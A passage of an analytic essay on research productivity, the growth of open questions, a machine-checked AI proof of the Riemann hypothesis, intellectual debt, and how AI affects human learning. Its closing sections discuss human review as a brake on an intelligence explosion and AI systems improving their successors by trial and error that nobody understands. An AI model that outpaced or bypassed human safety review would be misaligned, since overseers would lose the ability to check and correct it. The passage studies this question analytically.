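These figures treat a constant percentage increase as constant progress. Transistor density doubled in two years in both 1971 and 2014, but the starting density was about three million times higher in 2014. Measured by transistors added to a given area, each researcher in 2014 achieved roughly 165,000 times as much as one in 1971. Economists have reason to prefer percentages, since they want to explain steady percentage growth in incomes. But "harder to find" then means that each further percentage point takes more work, and somebody counting individual discoveries may not notice any decline.

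Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, count ideas more directly, by using patents. They find that American firms now get more patents for a given amount of research than they did 45 years ago. Asterisk gives figures from an earlier version of their study:

- The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen 50% since 1977, although the ratio varies so much that the rise itself is uncertain.
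- Breakthrough patents per dollar of research have tripled. A breakthrough is a patent whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.
- The stock market value of the average patent has fallen.

Asterisk concludes that inventors are as productive as ever and that the problem is in markets, where better firms have stopped taking business from worse ones. A new seed can't raise crop yields if farmers don't plant it, and Bloom and colleagues' method would count the lack of improvement as a failure of research.

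This is a good objection to the figures for crops and for the whole economy, but a weaker one for chips, because transistor density is a technical measurement that doesn't depend much on which firm wins customers. Patents are also an imperfect measure, since companies can split an invention into several patents and their habits can change for legal reasons. Benjamin Jones cites studies from 1984 and 1993 that found patents per researcher falling, the opposite of what Fort and colleagues find for a mostly later period. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five ways of measuring research productivity and says that they don't rise and fall together.

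The burden of knowledge probably exists, but falling research productivity is poor evidence of its size. Where productivity has clearly fallen, researchers may have used up the easy ideas, which would happen even if nobody had to study for longer. Jones says the two effects act on growth in a similar way, which makes them hard to distinguish using growth figures alone.

### The time it takes to catch up

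A large research community could slow down for another reason. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, model N researchers who each have a level of knowledge, starting at zero. Each acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. In the most favourable version, it works like this:

1. A researcher at the highest level makes a discovery and moves up one level, alone at the front.
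2. Anyone else who acts spends the time catching up and joins the front.
3. The next discovery comes when somebody already at the front acts again.

With more researchers, there are more actions in every unit of time, but a larger proportion go on catching up. Nunn and colleagues show that the speed of progress is approximately

√(2N ÷ π)

Increasing the number of researchers from 100 to 10,000 makes the community advance only ten times as fast, from about 8 levels per unit of time to about 80. The proportion of actions that are discoveries falls from about 8% to 0.8%.

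The result is an upper limit for models of this kind, because everyone always knows who is ahead. In a less favourable version, researchers don't know who is ahead, so they choose at random between trying to innovate and learning from a random colleague. If they spend half their time on each, two researchers advance about 0.72 levels per unit of time, and a community of any size advances less than about 1.36. Researchers in larger communities should spend more of their time learning.

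Nunn and colleagues suggest that this could help explain the results of Bloom and colleagues. In the favourable version, 18 times as many chip researchers would make progress about 4.2 times as fast, so output per researcher would fall by a factor of 4.2. It actually fell by a factor of 18, which leaves another factor of 4.2 for other causes. However, the model has no burden of knowledge in Jones's sense. Catching up takes one action however much humanity already knows, so the number of colleagues slows each researcher down, rather than the amount of existing knowledge.

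### Knowledge that breeds knowledge, and loses it

All these accounts assume that K(t) keeps growing. Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, models what could stop it. If v is the rate at which new knowledge appears, then

dv/dt = av²(1 − bv) − cv

The term av² represents existing knowledge producing more knowledge, which on its own would give singular growth. The factor (1 − bv) represents resource shortages and environmental damage, which limit the rate to 1/b. The last term covers losses that occur because old knowledge falls out of use, false information takes time to filter out, and people resist new ideas. The equation has no separate term for upkeep, but Dolgonosov notes that bringing lapsed knowledge back into use takes money that could have paid for new research.

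Let y be the rate as a fraction of its ceiling. The rate holds steady when growth balances loss, which happens when

y(1 − y) = μ, where μ = bc ÷ a

The left side can never exceed 1/4, so if μ is above 1/4, loss always exceeds gain and the production of knowledge eventually stops. If μ is below 1/4, the outcome depends on the starting rate, as Dolgonosov's examples show.

| μ | Starting rate, as a share of the ceiling | What happens to the rate |
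| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 5% | Falls to zero |
| 0.05 | 10% | Rises to 95% |
| 0.05 | 400% | Falls to 95% |
| 0.30 | Any | Falls to zero |

Dolgonosov fits the model to international patent applications since 1998, which levelled off at around 300,000 a year in about 2020. The fit gives a μ of 0.04 and a starting rate in 1900 of 5% of the ceiling, just above the 4.2% below which knowledge production would die out. That small margin depends on the loss rate, which assumes that technologies last about 100 years, an order-of-magnitude guess. If they lasted 80 years and the other values stayed the same, the equation would predict that knowledge production died out instead of rising to today's level. The fit shows that the equation can produce a curve of the right shape, but we can't use it to judge how close civilisation is to a collapse.

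In a longer-term version, losses and shortages grow as knowledge accumulates. If together they grow faster than the breeding effect, the apparent plateau is temporary and the rate eventually falls to zero. In Dolgonosov's example this takes about 2.1 million units of time, which would be more than eight million years with the four-year unit of the patent fit.

Even then, the total stock of knowledge in the equation stops growing but never shrinks, so one person's relative ignorance would level off. Other models allow the stock to fall. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), the cost of checking ideas rises with the number of ideas and can outweigh the gain from new ones. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), too much knowledge can make discovery so difficult that new findings no longer replace what becomes obsolete. The stock then shrinks until discovery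 gets easier, and may overshoot and restart the cycle. During each decline, the gap K(t) − k would narrow without anyone having learned more.

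## The claim that questions multiply faster than answers

Lost knowledge would reduce relative ignorance but add to the open questions that Kelly counts, because people would no longer have the answers. Kelly, however, thinks the list is growing because humanity keeps learning.

Kelly's essay on The Technium starts from a calculation that the world's information has grown by 66% a year for decades, about ten times as fast as the output of concrete or paper. Kelly thinks knowledge is growing exponentially too, but scientists are not running out of puzzles. Physicists call 96% of the universe's matter and energy "dark", which Kelly considers a euphemism for ignorance. He argues that every answer raises at least two new questions, so questions grow "exponentially faster" than answers and science "chiefly expands our ignorance rather than our knowledge".

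Dark matter shows that the puzzles haven't run out, but a long list isn't necessarily a growing one.

### What two questions per answer would produce

Let b be the average number of new questions that each answer raises. An answer takes one question off the list and adds b, so

open questions = starting stock + (b − 1) × answers given

The list grows if b is above 1 and eventually runs out if b is below 1. The table starts with 100 open questions and no answers. In the last column, b is 2 for the first 100 answers and 3 for the next 100, then rises by 1 each time the number of answers doubles.

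| Answers given | b = 0.9 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b rises from 2 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 90 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| 200 | 80 | 300 | 500 | 400 |
| 400 | 60 | 500 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 800 | 20 | 900 | 1,700 | 2,600 |
| 1,600 | none left | 1,700 | 3,300 | 6,600 |

With b at 2, each answer adds a net one open question, so the number of open questions grows only as fast as the number of answers. The share of all questions asked that have been answered rises from a third after 100 answers to nearly half after 1,600. The share also rises when b is higher. With b at 3, it rises from a quarter towards a third.

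If each answer raises two new questions (b = 2), knowledge and ignorance grow equally. Each answer adds one item to what people know and, because it also settles a question, a net one to what they are still asking. Ignorance grows faster than knowledge only if b is above 2.

For questions to keep multiplying faster than answers, b has to rise. In the last column, the share of questions with an answer falls from a third to about a fifth. Kelly's "at least two" allows for this, but the essay gives no figures for b at any date. The closest it comes to an argument is the claim that more disruptive tools lead to more disruptive questions, but questions can become more disruptive without becoming more numerous.

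New tools might also raise questions before anyone has answered any. Kelly credits the particle accelerator with generating the questions that led to everything we know about subatomic particles. If tools added questions at an ever faster rate, the list could outgrow the answers even with b fixed at 2.

But one answer can settle many questions. Newton's law of gravity explained falling objects, the orbits of the planets and the tides. Suppose 99 answers out of 100 each settle one question and raise two, which lengthens the list by 99. If the hundredth settles 101 questions and raises two, the list returns to its original length. An occasional unifying theory could therefore cancel the growth Kelly describes, and somebody who looked only at ordinary discoveries would miss this effect.

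The equation also doesn't determine how fast the list grows over time. If b is 2 and a fixed number of scientists answer 1,000 questions a year, the list grows linearly, by 1,000 questions a year. If scientists instead answer 5% of the open questions each year, the list grows exponentially, by 5% a year. But the second case requires research capacity to grow as fast as the list, so Kelly's loop needs a growing supply of researchers or better tools.

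Kelly adds that the widening gap between two exponential curves is itself an exponential curve. This is exactly true when both curves grow at the same percentage rate, which is the case Kelly rejects. If questions grow at a faster rate than answers, the gap becomes approximately exponential in the long run.

Torres begins with an older image of the same idea, a saying credited to Blaise Pascal that knowledge is like a sphere, and the larger it gets, the larger its contact with the unknown. This image has a similar problem, because a sphere with 1,000 times the volume has only 100 times the surface. If knowledge behaved this way, the number of open questions would grow, but more slowly than what people knew.

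### Is a new question a gain or a loss?

Torres objects that Kelly confuses not knowing an answer with not knowing that there is a question. People in the Ice Age knew nothing about dark matter. We know hardly more, but we know that there is something to find out. In Donald Rumsfeld's terms, science turns unknown unknowns into known unknowns, and then into known knowns. Torres thinks the first step is already progress, so we would know more than our ancestors did even if modern science had produced only questions.

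Torres proposes counting the questions that people could ask but haven't. Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and b is 2. The table compares this measure with Kelly's and adds a third that counts every question without an answer.

| Measure of ignorance | After 100 answers | After 1,600 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked but not answered (Kelly) | 200 | 1,700 |
| Possible but not asked (Torres) | 9,700 | 6,700 |
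| Possible but not answered | 9,900 | 8,400 |

Kelly's measure rises more than eightfold over the same history in which the other two fall. So a longer list of open questions can be a sign of progress, as Torres argues.

By Torres's own measure, though, a civilisation that had asked every possible question and answered none would have no ignorance at all. The third measure avoids this odd result and also shows why Kelly's list can be a poor guide to the long run. If there are 10,000 possible questions and b is 2, people will have asked them all after 4,950 answers. The list of open questions peaks there at 5,050, then shrinks by one with each further answer. Kelly's remark that "we have not yet reached our maximum ignorance" would fit a civilisation whose list was still growing.

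Torres acknowledges that all this assumes a finite number of possible questions. Torres thinks the number is finite because, if everything in the universe is physical, there should be a complete description of it. A reader replied that no final theory could describe poetry that nobody has written yet. Torres answered that a final theory would only have to explain every type of phenomenon, not list every instance. That might limit the number of questions in basic physics, but people also ask about instances, such as whether a particular bridge is safe.

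Kelly could answer that the definition counts open questions, and that being pleased to have them doesn't reduce their number. A better reply, which the essay doesn't make, is that technology creates needs as well as revealing mysteries. In 1900 nobody needed to know how to store spent reactor fuel safely for thousands of years. That ignorance became a serious problem only after engineers built reactors. Torres's account doesn't fit this case, because people created the need for an answer rather than discovering an ignorance that had always mattered.

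AI has had a similar effect on science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. That question was hardly urgent before machines could produce such a wave. Torres is right about dark matter, but a list of questions that grows because people keep creating problems for themselves is worse news.

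### Can anyone count questions?

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, agrees that learning enlarges the scope of ignorance. He says this about individuals, who can never master more than a tiny fraction of the available facts, and doesn't claim that ignorance grows at any particular rate. He also denies that anyone can measure ignorance. We can measure information by the shelves or computer memory it takes up, but there is no common unit for adding up ignorance of different subjects.

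Rescher argues that we cannot measure how much we have left to learn, because knowledge in general has no total to measure against. Explorers could work out how much of the Earth they had yet to map because they knew roughly how big it was. A few small fields of knowledge also have a total, such as the contents of Boston's 1995 telephone directory. We can tell whether we know enough to answer today's questions, but not whether we know enough to answer the ones that will grow out of them.

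This is a bigger problem for Torres than for Kelly, because Torres's argument depends on the total number of possible questions, which nobody can estimate. Kelly's depends only on the questions people have asked, many of which are on record.

Kelly still has to decide what counts as one question. "What is dark matter?" could be a single question or several hundred about its mass, origin and behavior. Rescher argues that if one person doesn't know one fact and another doesn't know a second, neither knows the two combined, so the combination is a further unknown. Ten questions likewise become 1,023 if we also count every combination of them. So b could be 2 or 200, depending on how we count.

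A consistent rule for counting questions would partly solve this. Researchers could take questions that scientists answered in the 1950s, the 1980s and the 2010s, count the new questions that later papers raised in response, and see whether the average number per answer had changed. The absolute number would depend on the rule, but a clear rise would support Kelly's claim that questions multiply faster than answers.

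Even a reliable count would treat every question as equal. Suppose a trial shows that a drug cures a deadly disease, and doctors then ask ten questions about doses and side effects. The list is nine questions longer, but hardly anyone would want to give up the cure. Kelly seems to care about importance too, since the essay predicts "huge" questions and uses the 96% figure, which is a share of matter and energy, not a number of questions. Weighting questions by importance would fit that concern better, but people often can't tell how important a question is until they have answered it.

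### A growing backlog of hypotheses

The closest current evidence is a September 2026 survey of 637 American and British scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. They were comparing with three years earlier, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

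Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The percentages are also shares of scientists, not of hypotheses. If, out of every 100 scientists, 41 had each gained two hypotheses and 25 had each lost ten, the total backlog would have fallen by 168 hypotheses.

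A hypothesis isn't a question either. Ten hypotheses about why a drug fails add ten items to a laboratory's backlog, but they are all possible answers to one question, so the backlog can grow without anyone asking a new one.

The growth probably has a different cause as well. DeepTech imagines a research group that proposes ten promising ideas a month and can test eight. With AI, it proposes 100 and can test ten, so its backlog grows by 90 a month instead of two, although it gets only two more results. In Kelly's account, answers produce the new questions, whereas this backlog grows because AI has made ideas much easier to propose than to test, and it would grow whether b was 2 or 0.5.

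Faster experiments would help distinguish the two explanations. In DeepTech's example, the backlog would stop growing if robots let the group test 100 ideas a month. But if Kelly is right, the extra answers would raise more questions, and the list would grow faster than before.

The survey therefore gives Kelly only weak support. It suggests that people can produce things to investigate faster than they can investigate them, which is part of what Kelly claims, but it provides little evidence about how important those things are. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the quality of the hypotheses wasn't a specific focus of the study, although many seemed worth considering.

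### Has AI raised bigger questions?

Kelly expected AI, along with fusion power and quantum computing, to raise thousands of huge questions that nobody could have thought to ask before. AI does help scientists decide what to study. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* reports that 68% of the more than 1,800 scientists it covers used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. In the full paper of the same name, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that scientists exploring new directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

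The evidence on whether these questions are bigger is mixed. Most of the scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues said AI had broadened research agendas and raised ambitions. But about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work, and DeepTech reports that fewer than 30% had become more willing to try risky topics. A preference for safer projects makes sense if AI is most useful where data are plentiful and results are easy to check.

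*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to identify research that relied on AI. It found that AI tools increased individual scientists' impact but narrowed the focus of science as a whole. If that continues, AI could add many questions to Kelly's list, most of them close to ones scientists were already asking.

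## What advanced machines do to human understanding

A machine can settle one of Kelly's open questions before anybody understands the answer. If machines improve quickly, the gap between what is known and what people understand could widen. But machines that find answers might also be good at teaching them, which would narrow the gap. And if people insist on understanding each improvement in the machines before they allow the next, the gap could slow progress.

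### Can a machine always explain its decisions?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that advanced AI will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people.

Suppose a neural network uses 100 facts about each applicant to decide who gets a loan. An applicant who is given all 100 facts and all of the network's weights has a copy of the network, which explains very little. The applicant can follow an explanation that lists only the two most important facts, but the other 98 also affected the decision, and the two alone might have led to a different one.

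Yampolskiy bases his general argument on data compression. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole model while keeping everything relevant to the decision. But no method can shorten every possible message without losing information. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits and only six strings of one or two digits, so no code can give each of the eight a shorter string of its own. An AI could make only decisions it can explain, but Yampolskiy points out that it would then pass over some better ones.

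This argument's weakness is that it covers all possible strings, most of which are random. Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem had the same problem. A trained network works because the world has patterns, and patterns make short descriptions possible.

An accurate explanation also doesn't have to reproduce the whole calculation. Suppose the bank adds up points and lends to anyone with a total above zero. An applicant's income adds 40 points, their debts subtract 10, and each of the other 98 facts can add or subtract at most 0.2. Together, those 98 can subtract at most 19.6 points, so income and debts alone guarantee the loan. This explanation is short and completely accurate. It wouldn't work for an applicant whose total was close to zero, or for a network in which the facts interact in complicated ways. Yampolskiy is probably right that some decisions have no such explanation, but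 we can't tell from the compression argument how many.

Even a perfect explanation might be too long or complex for anyone to understand. A chess program can justify a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the shortest justification had millions of steps, a computer could check it but no person could understand it. Mathematicians now have a real example of this problem.

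### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Alpöge released no version in ordinary mathematical prose. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written version at about 60,000 pages and adds that Alpöge's earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke.

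Checking the proof took about a day. By that evening two independently written checkers had accepted all of it, as Sutherland recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The next day the people who maintain Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had to establish:

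1. The statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported that it does.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools confirmed this.
4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

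Only the first of these requires anyone to understand number theory, and they need to understand the question rather than the proof. That is why people could be sure of the result so quickly without knowing how the argument worked.

A much shorter version, of about 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November from Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude. It was less than half a percent of the original length, and the same reader could finish it in under three days. But Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the team also posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines. That is about four times as long as the compact version, presumably because some lines that a computer doesn't need are useful to a person.

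### What mathematicians have understood so far

Mathematicians had a map of the argument almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians already understand well:

- **The estimate.** Tools from several parts of number theory show that a certain running total, calculated from the primes, stays below a limit over arbitrarily late stretches of numbers.
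- **The analysis.** If the hypothesis were false in one particular way, the total would have to break that limit somewhere. So it can't be false in that way.
- **The reflection.** A known symmetry rules out the remaining ways in which it could be false.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the estimate. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used three AI systems to help write a guide to the proof. Two days after the announcement, the guide had reached 265 pages. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Readers can follow the overall argument but have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

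Alpöge admits to little mastery of some of the mathematics involved and expects much shorter arguments to follow. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Many mathematicians are interested in finding out. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for Thorne's talk on 1 December.

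The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, treats correctness and understanding as separate achievements. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It adds that the principles behind the prize rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

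In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something people can share and that gives them insight, and by that definition the Lean code isn't one. This is mostly a dispute about the word "proof". They acknowledge that mathematicians' own proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, so the machine-checked version gives us better grounds for believing the theorem than a typical journal article would. But they are right that mathematicians wanted more than confirmation that the hypothesis is true. Most already believed it, and they hoped a proof would teach them something about the primes.

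The case also shows a limit of relative ignorance as a measure, since the proof hardly changes anyone's relative ignorance. Anyone can learn in a sentence that the hypothesis is true, which adds one fact both to what humanity knows and to what that person knows. The reasons it is true don't yet count toward either, because no human fully understands them. The proof does widen the gap between what is in the machine-checked record and what humanity as a whole understands, but relative ignorance doesn't measure that gap.

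*A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the question of whether mathematicians as a group can know something when none of them has read the proof. One reasonable answer is that they know it the way most of us know the distance to the Sun, from a source we have good reason to trust. The comparison is imperfect because some astronomers can explain how they measured that distance, whereas no mathematician has read the proof.

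### Intellectual debt

In 2019, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain used the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they use an answer that works before anybody knows why it works. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for most of a century before researchers could convincingly explain how it worked. Zittrain worried that machine learning would produce many such answers and that they would interact in ways nobody could foresee.

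People can repay an intellectual debt by working out the explanation later, so the total debt grows only if answers arrive faster than explanations. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the leading mathematician Terence Tao (2026) divides the solution of a mathematical problem into five stages: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone writes it up clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and textbooks absorb it in its best form. He expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can get them through the later stages, and he considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable.

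Suppose AI produces 100 proofs in a field in the first year and doubles its output each year, while the field's mathematicians can digest up to 120 a year. The backlog would be at least 80 proofs by the end of the second year and 360 by the end of the third.

| Year | New proofs | Proofs digested that year | Backlog at the end | Share of all proofs digested so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
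| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 73% |
| 3 | 400 | 120 | 360 | 49% |
| 4 | 800 | 120 | 1,040 | 31% |

In this example, people understand more proofs every year, but a shrinking share of the total. If AI also helped them understand twice as many each year, the backlog would never build up.

Each AI proof may also take longer to digest than a human one. Tao says AI-written mathematics often covers trivial steps at length and the most interesting ones only briefly. Readers also learn where the difficulty is when a human author apologises for an awkward step or states a lemma with unusual care, so an AI that polishes everything removes a useful signal.

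AI proofs also seem to draw on different earlier results than human proofs do. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the results that proofs cite and found that AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs. AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge when they were complex, so a mathematician's sense of how an argument usually goes may be least helpful with the hardest proofs.

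*An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) predicts that writing explanations will be much harder for AI than turning ordinary proofs into formal ones, because a good explanation depends on the mathematical context and on what the audience already knows. Tao is more optimistic and expects AI's exposition to improve considerably. The Riemann case partly supports both views. AI helped Rubinstein draft 265 pages in two days, which would have been extraordinary for an unaided author, but the draft left the hardest part unexplained.

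### When society has to keep up

Mathematicians could take ten years to understand the Riemann proof without terrible consequences, but political and military decisions often can't wait for an explanation. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If technology sped up tenfold and people didn't, it would be as if everybody were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

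MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "epistemic disruption" for the effects of an intelligence explosion on society's ability to work out what is true. AI might become extremely persuasive, and new ideologies might spread fast. People might reject sound arguments, or ignore a discovery as important as the Earth's motion around the Sun. They nevertheless think the overall effect will probably be good, because AI can also check facts, make forecasts and give advice, and users will tend to prefer honest models.

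That last reason is shaky, because users can prefer honest models only if they can tell which ones are honest, and this is hardest on subjects they don't understand. Mathematicians could trust the Riemann proof because several independent programs had checked it against a statement that everybody accepted. Nobody has a program that can do the same for a claim about a new weapon or economic policy. A forecaster's track record is a partial substitute, but there would be little time to build one.

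### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

Controlled experiments suggest that whether AI helps or harms understanding depends on how people use it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI on the practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice and about as well as the group without AI on the exam.

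Adults can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant weren't significantly faster than those who worked alone, and they averaged 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the others. Some people in the AI group scored well, particularly those who asked the assistant to explain things.

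The best result for AI comes from a Harvard physics course. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025), 194 students studied one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a well-run class. They typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers had built the tutor around established teaching methods and supplied it with worked solutions, so the result isn't evidence about chatbots in general.

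These experiments measured learning over hours or weeks, so they can't show what happens to people who use AI for years. They also covered material that human teachers already understood. A tutor for the Riemann proof would have to explain an argument that no teacher has mastered, and nobody could give the tutor a good explanation in advance.

Faster learning would also narrow the gap only slightly if total knowledge kept growing exponentially. The steady learner in the earlier example learned 100 facts every 15 years while humanity's total doubled, and after 60 years knew 0.31% of it. Learning twice as fast would raise that to 0.56%. AI teaching could make people far better at what they choose to study without giving any of them a grasp of human knowledge as a whole.

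### Could a superintelligence know it for us?

Torres (2014), in *Transhumanism and Philosophy*, hopes that a different kind of mind could grasp human knowledge as a whole. People can't because they forget things and have too little time. A "weak" superintelligence would have no new kinds of thought, but it could remember all recorded human knowledge and think fast enough to use it.

A "strong" superintelligence would also have concepts that people can't acquire. Torres compares us to a dog, which can never understand what a stock market is. Philosophers call this limit cognitive closure. A mind may be able to ask a question but not answer it, which Torres suspects is true of us with consciousness and causation, or it may be unable even to ask the question, as a dog can't wonder about quarks. Torres argues that if philosophy has stalled because of closure, the remedy may be to build better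 philosophers.

The evidence for closure is thin. Philosophy might also make slow progress because philosophers have no agreed way to test an answer, and a cleverer mind wouldn't necessarily have one either. People can work with ideas they can't picture. Torres mentions theories with extra dimensions of space, which are barely intelligible even to the brightest people, yet physicists routinely calculate with them. We can't rule out concepts that are completely closed to us, but we couldn't list any.

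The Riemann proof gave people a chance to look for such concepts in a machine's work. In March 2026 Tao said that a problem of this kind would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador is a scientist but not a mathematician, and it is early to judge. If this holds up, the proof is closer to the work of Torres's weak superintelligence. It is too long and draws on too many fields for one person to absorb quickly, but each piece uses mathematics that people invented and can learn. That is very different from Hutter's fast simulated society, whose activity might look like noise to outsiders.

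The superintelligence's knowledge would not by itself make anyone else less ignorant. A person's relative ignorance falls only if that person learns something or humanity forgets something, and a machine that knows everything causes neither. If we count the machine's discoveries as part of what humanity knows, everyone's relative ignorance rises. Torres's proposal works directly only for someone who becomes the superintelligence, a possibility Torres allows for by including people with enhanced minds. Everyone else would have to be taught, which can't work for concepts their minds can't grasp.

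But the machine could reduce the harm that ignorance does by finding existing knowledge that people need and don't know how to find. A superintelligence could tell an engineer that a chemist had solved the same problem in the 1970s, or warn a government that two of its policies would interact badly. This would address the failures between specialisms that the breadth/depth trade-off makes likely. The people it advised would still be ignorant of nearly everything, and would have to trust it.

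### Human review as a brake

If people refused to rely on what they didn't understand, their ignorance would limit the speed of Good's loop. For example, if a laboratory spends ten weeks developing each new model and two weeks reviewing it, speeding up development alone can make progress at most six times as fast.

Review could also get slower. Suppose AI cuts development to one week, but each model is harder to understand than the last, so review time doubles every round. The rounds would then take 3, 5, 9 and 17 weeks, and the fourth would take longer than a round did before AI began to help. An explosion would be impossible under those conditions.

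However, review slows the loop only if the loop has to wait for it. Tao doesn't think journals can do without human referees, and says that authors and their tools can't optimise community acceptance by themselves. But an AI system can use a new theorem as soon as a computer has checked it, even before a journal accepts it. Similarly, a laboratory can adopt a better training method as soon as tests show that it works. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional timetables to limit how well people make decisions during an explosion. In their account, the technology keeps advancing even when people fall behind, so slow understanding leads mainly to worse decisions.

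AI could also take over some of the reviewing, as the Lean checkers did. That worked because experts had agreed in advance on a precise statement of what the proof had to prove. AI companies can similarly automate the capability reviews that help them decide whether to go faster, since a program can score a new model on thousands of problems overnight. But they have no agreed formal statement of what it means for a model to be safe, so they still need people for the reviews that might lead them to stop. The company or the law determines how long it waits for those people to finish.

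Tao mentions that AI could also slow down without anyone intending it. AI tools are good at mathematics partly because they learned from theories that people had spent centuries tidying up. If people can't tidy up the new results, later systems might have poorer material to learn from. This effect looks weak, because Claude helped to cut the Riemann proof to less than half a percent of its length in five days. But shortening a proof doesn't necessarily reveal the best way to think about it, and Tao expects AI to help least with that final stage of tidying up.

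### Improving a design that nobody understands

Loosemore and Goertzel gave only one absolute prerequisite for an intelligence explosion, which was that the AI understand its own design. If that understanding had to be complete, there might be a mathematical obstacle. Yampolskiy cites a theorem by the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth that no agent, human or artificial, can meet a strict logical standard of self-comprehension. Charlesworth suggests that agents might need some form of self-comprehension for a kind of self-reflection that helps them improve themselves.

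But people regularly improve neural networks without ever having met that standard. The basic training method requires very little insight into what a network has learned. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a single weight of 3. Given an input of 2, it produces 6, but the correct answer is 10, so the squared error is 16. If the weight rises to 3.1, the output is 6.2 and the squared error falls to 14.44. Raising the weight helps, so the training program raises it a little and tries the next example. A large model has billions of weights, and calculus gives the direction to move all of them at once, so nobody has to know what any one weight does.

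Researchers improve the training method in much the same way. They train one small model with the old method and another with the new, and keep the method whose model makes fewer mistakes on problems that neither has seen. They need to understand the training code, which people wrote and can read, and have good ideas about what to try. An AI working on its successor needs the same things, and a map of its own weights would help but isn't necessary. So Loosemore and Goertzel's prerequisite is too strong if "design" means everything inside the finished network, but reasonable if it means the procedure that produced the network.

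Besides requiring extra experiments, trial and error improves what the tests measure but can leave everything else the same or make it worse. An engineer who understands a bridge can spot a weak joint before any load test finds it. Somebody who doesn't understand a network can't find a flaw by inspection and has to think of a test that would reveal it. If AI systems design their successors by trial and error, each model can be better than the last for reasons that neither people nor the models understand. The loop could then continue, adding to the intellectual debt with every round.
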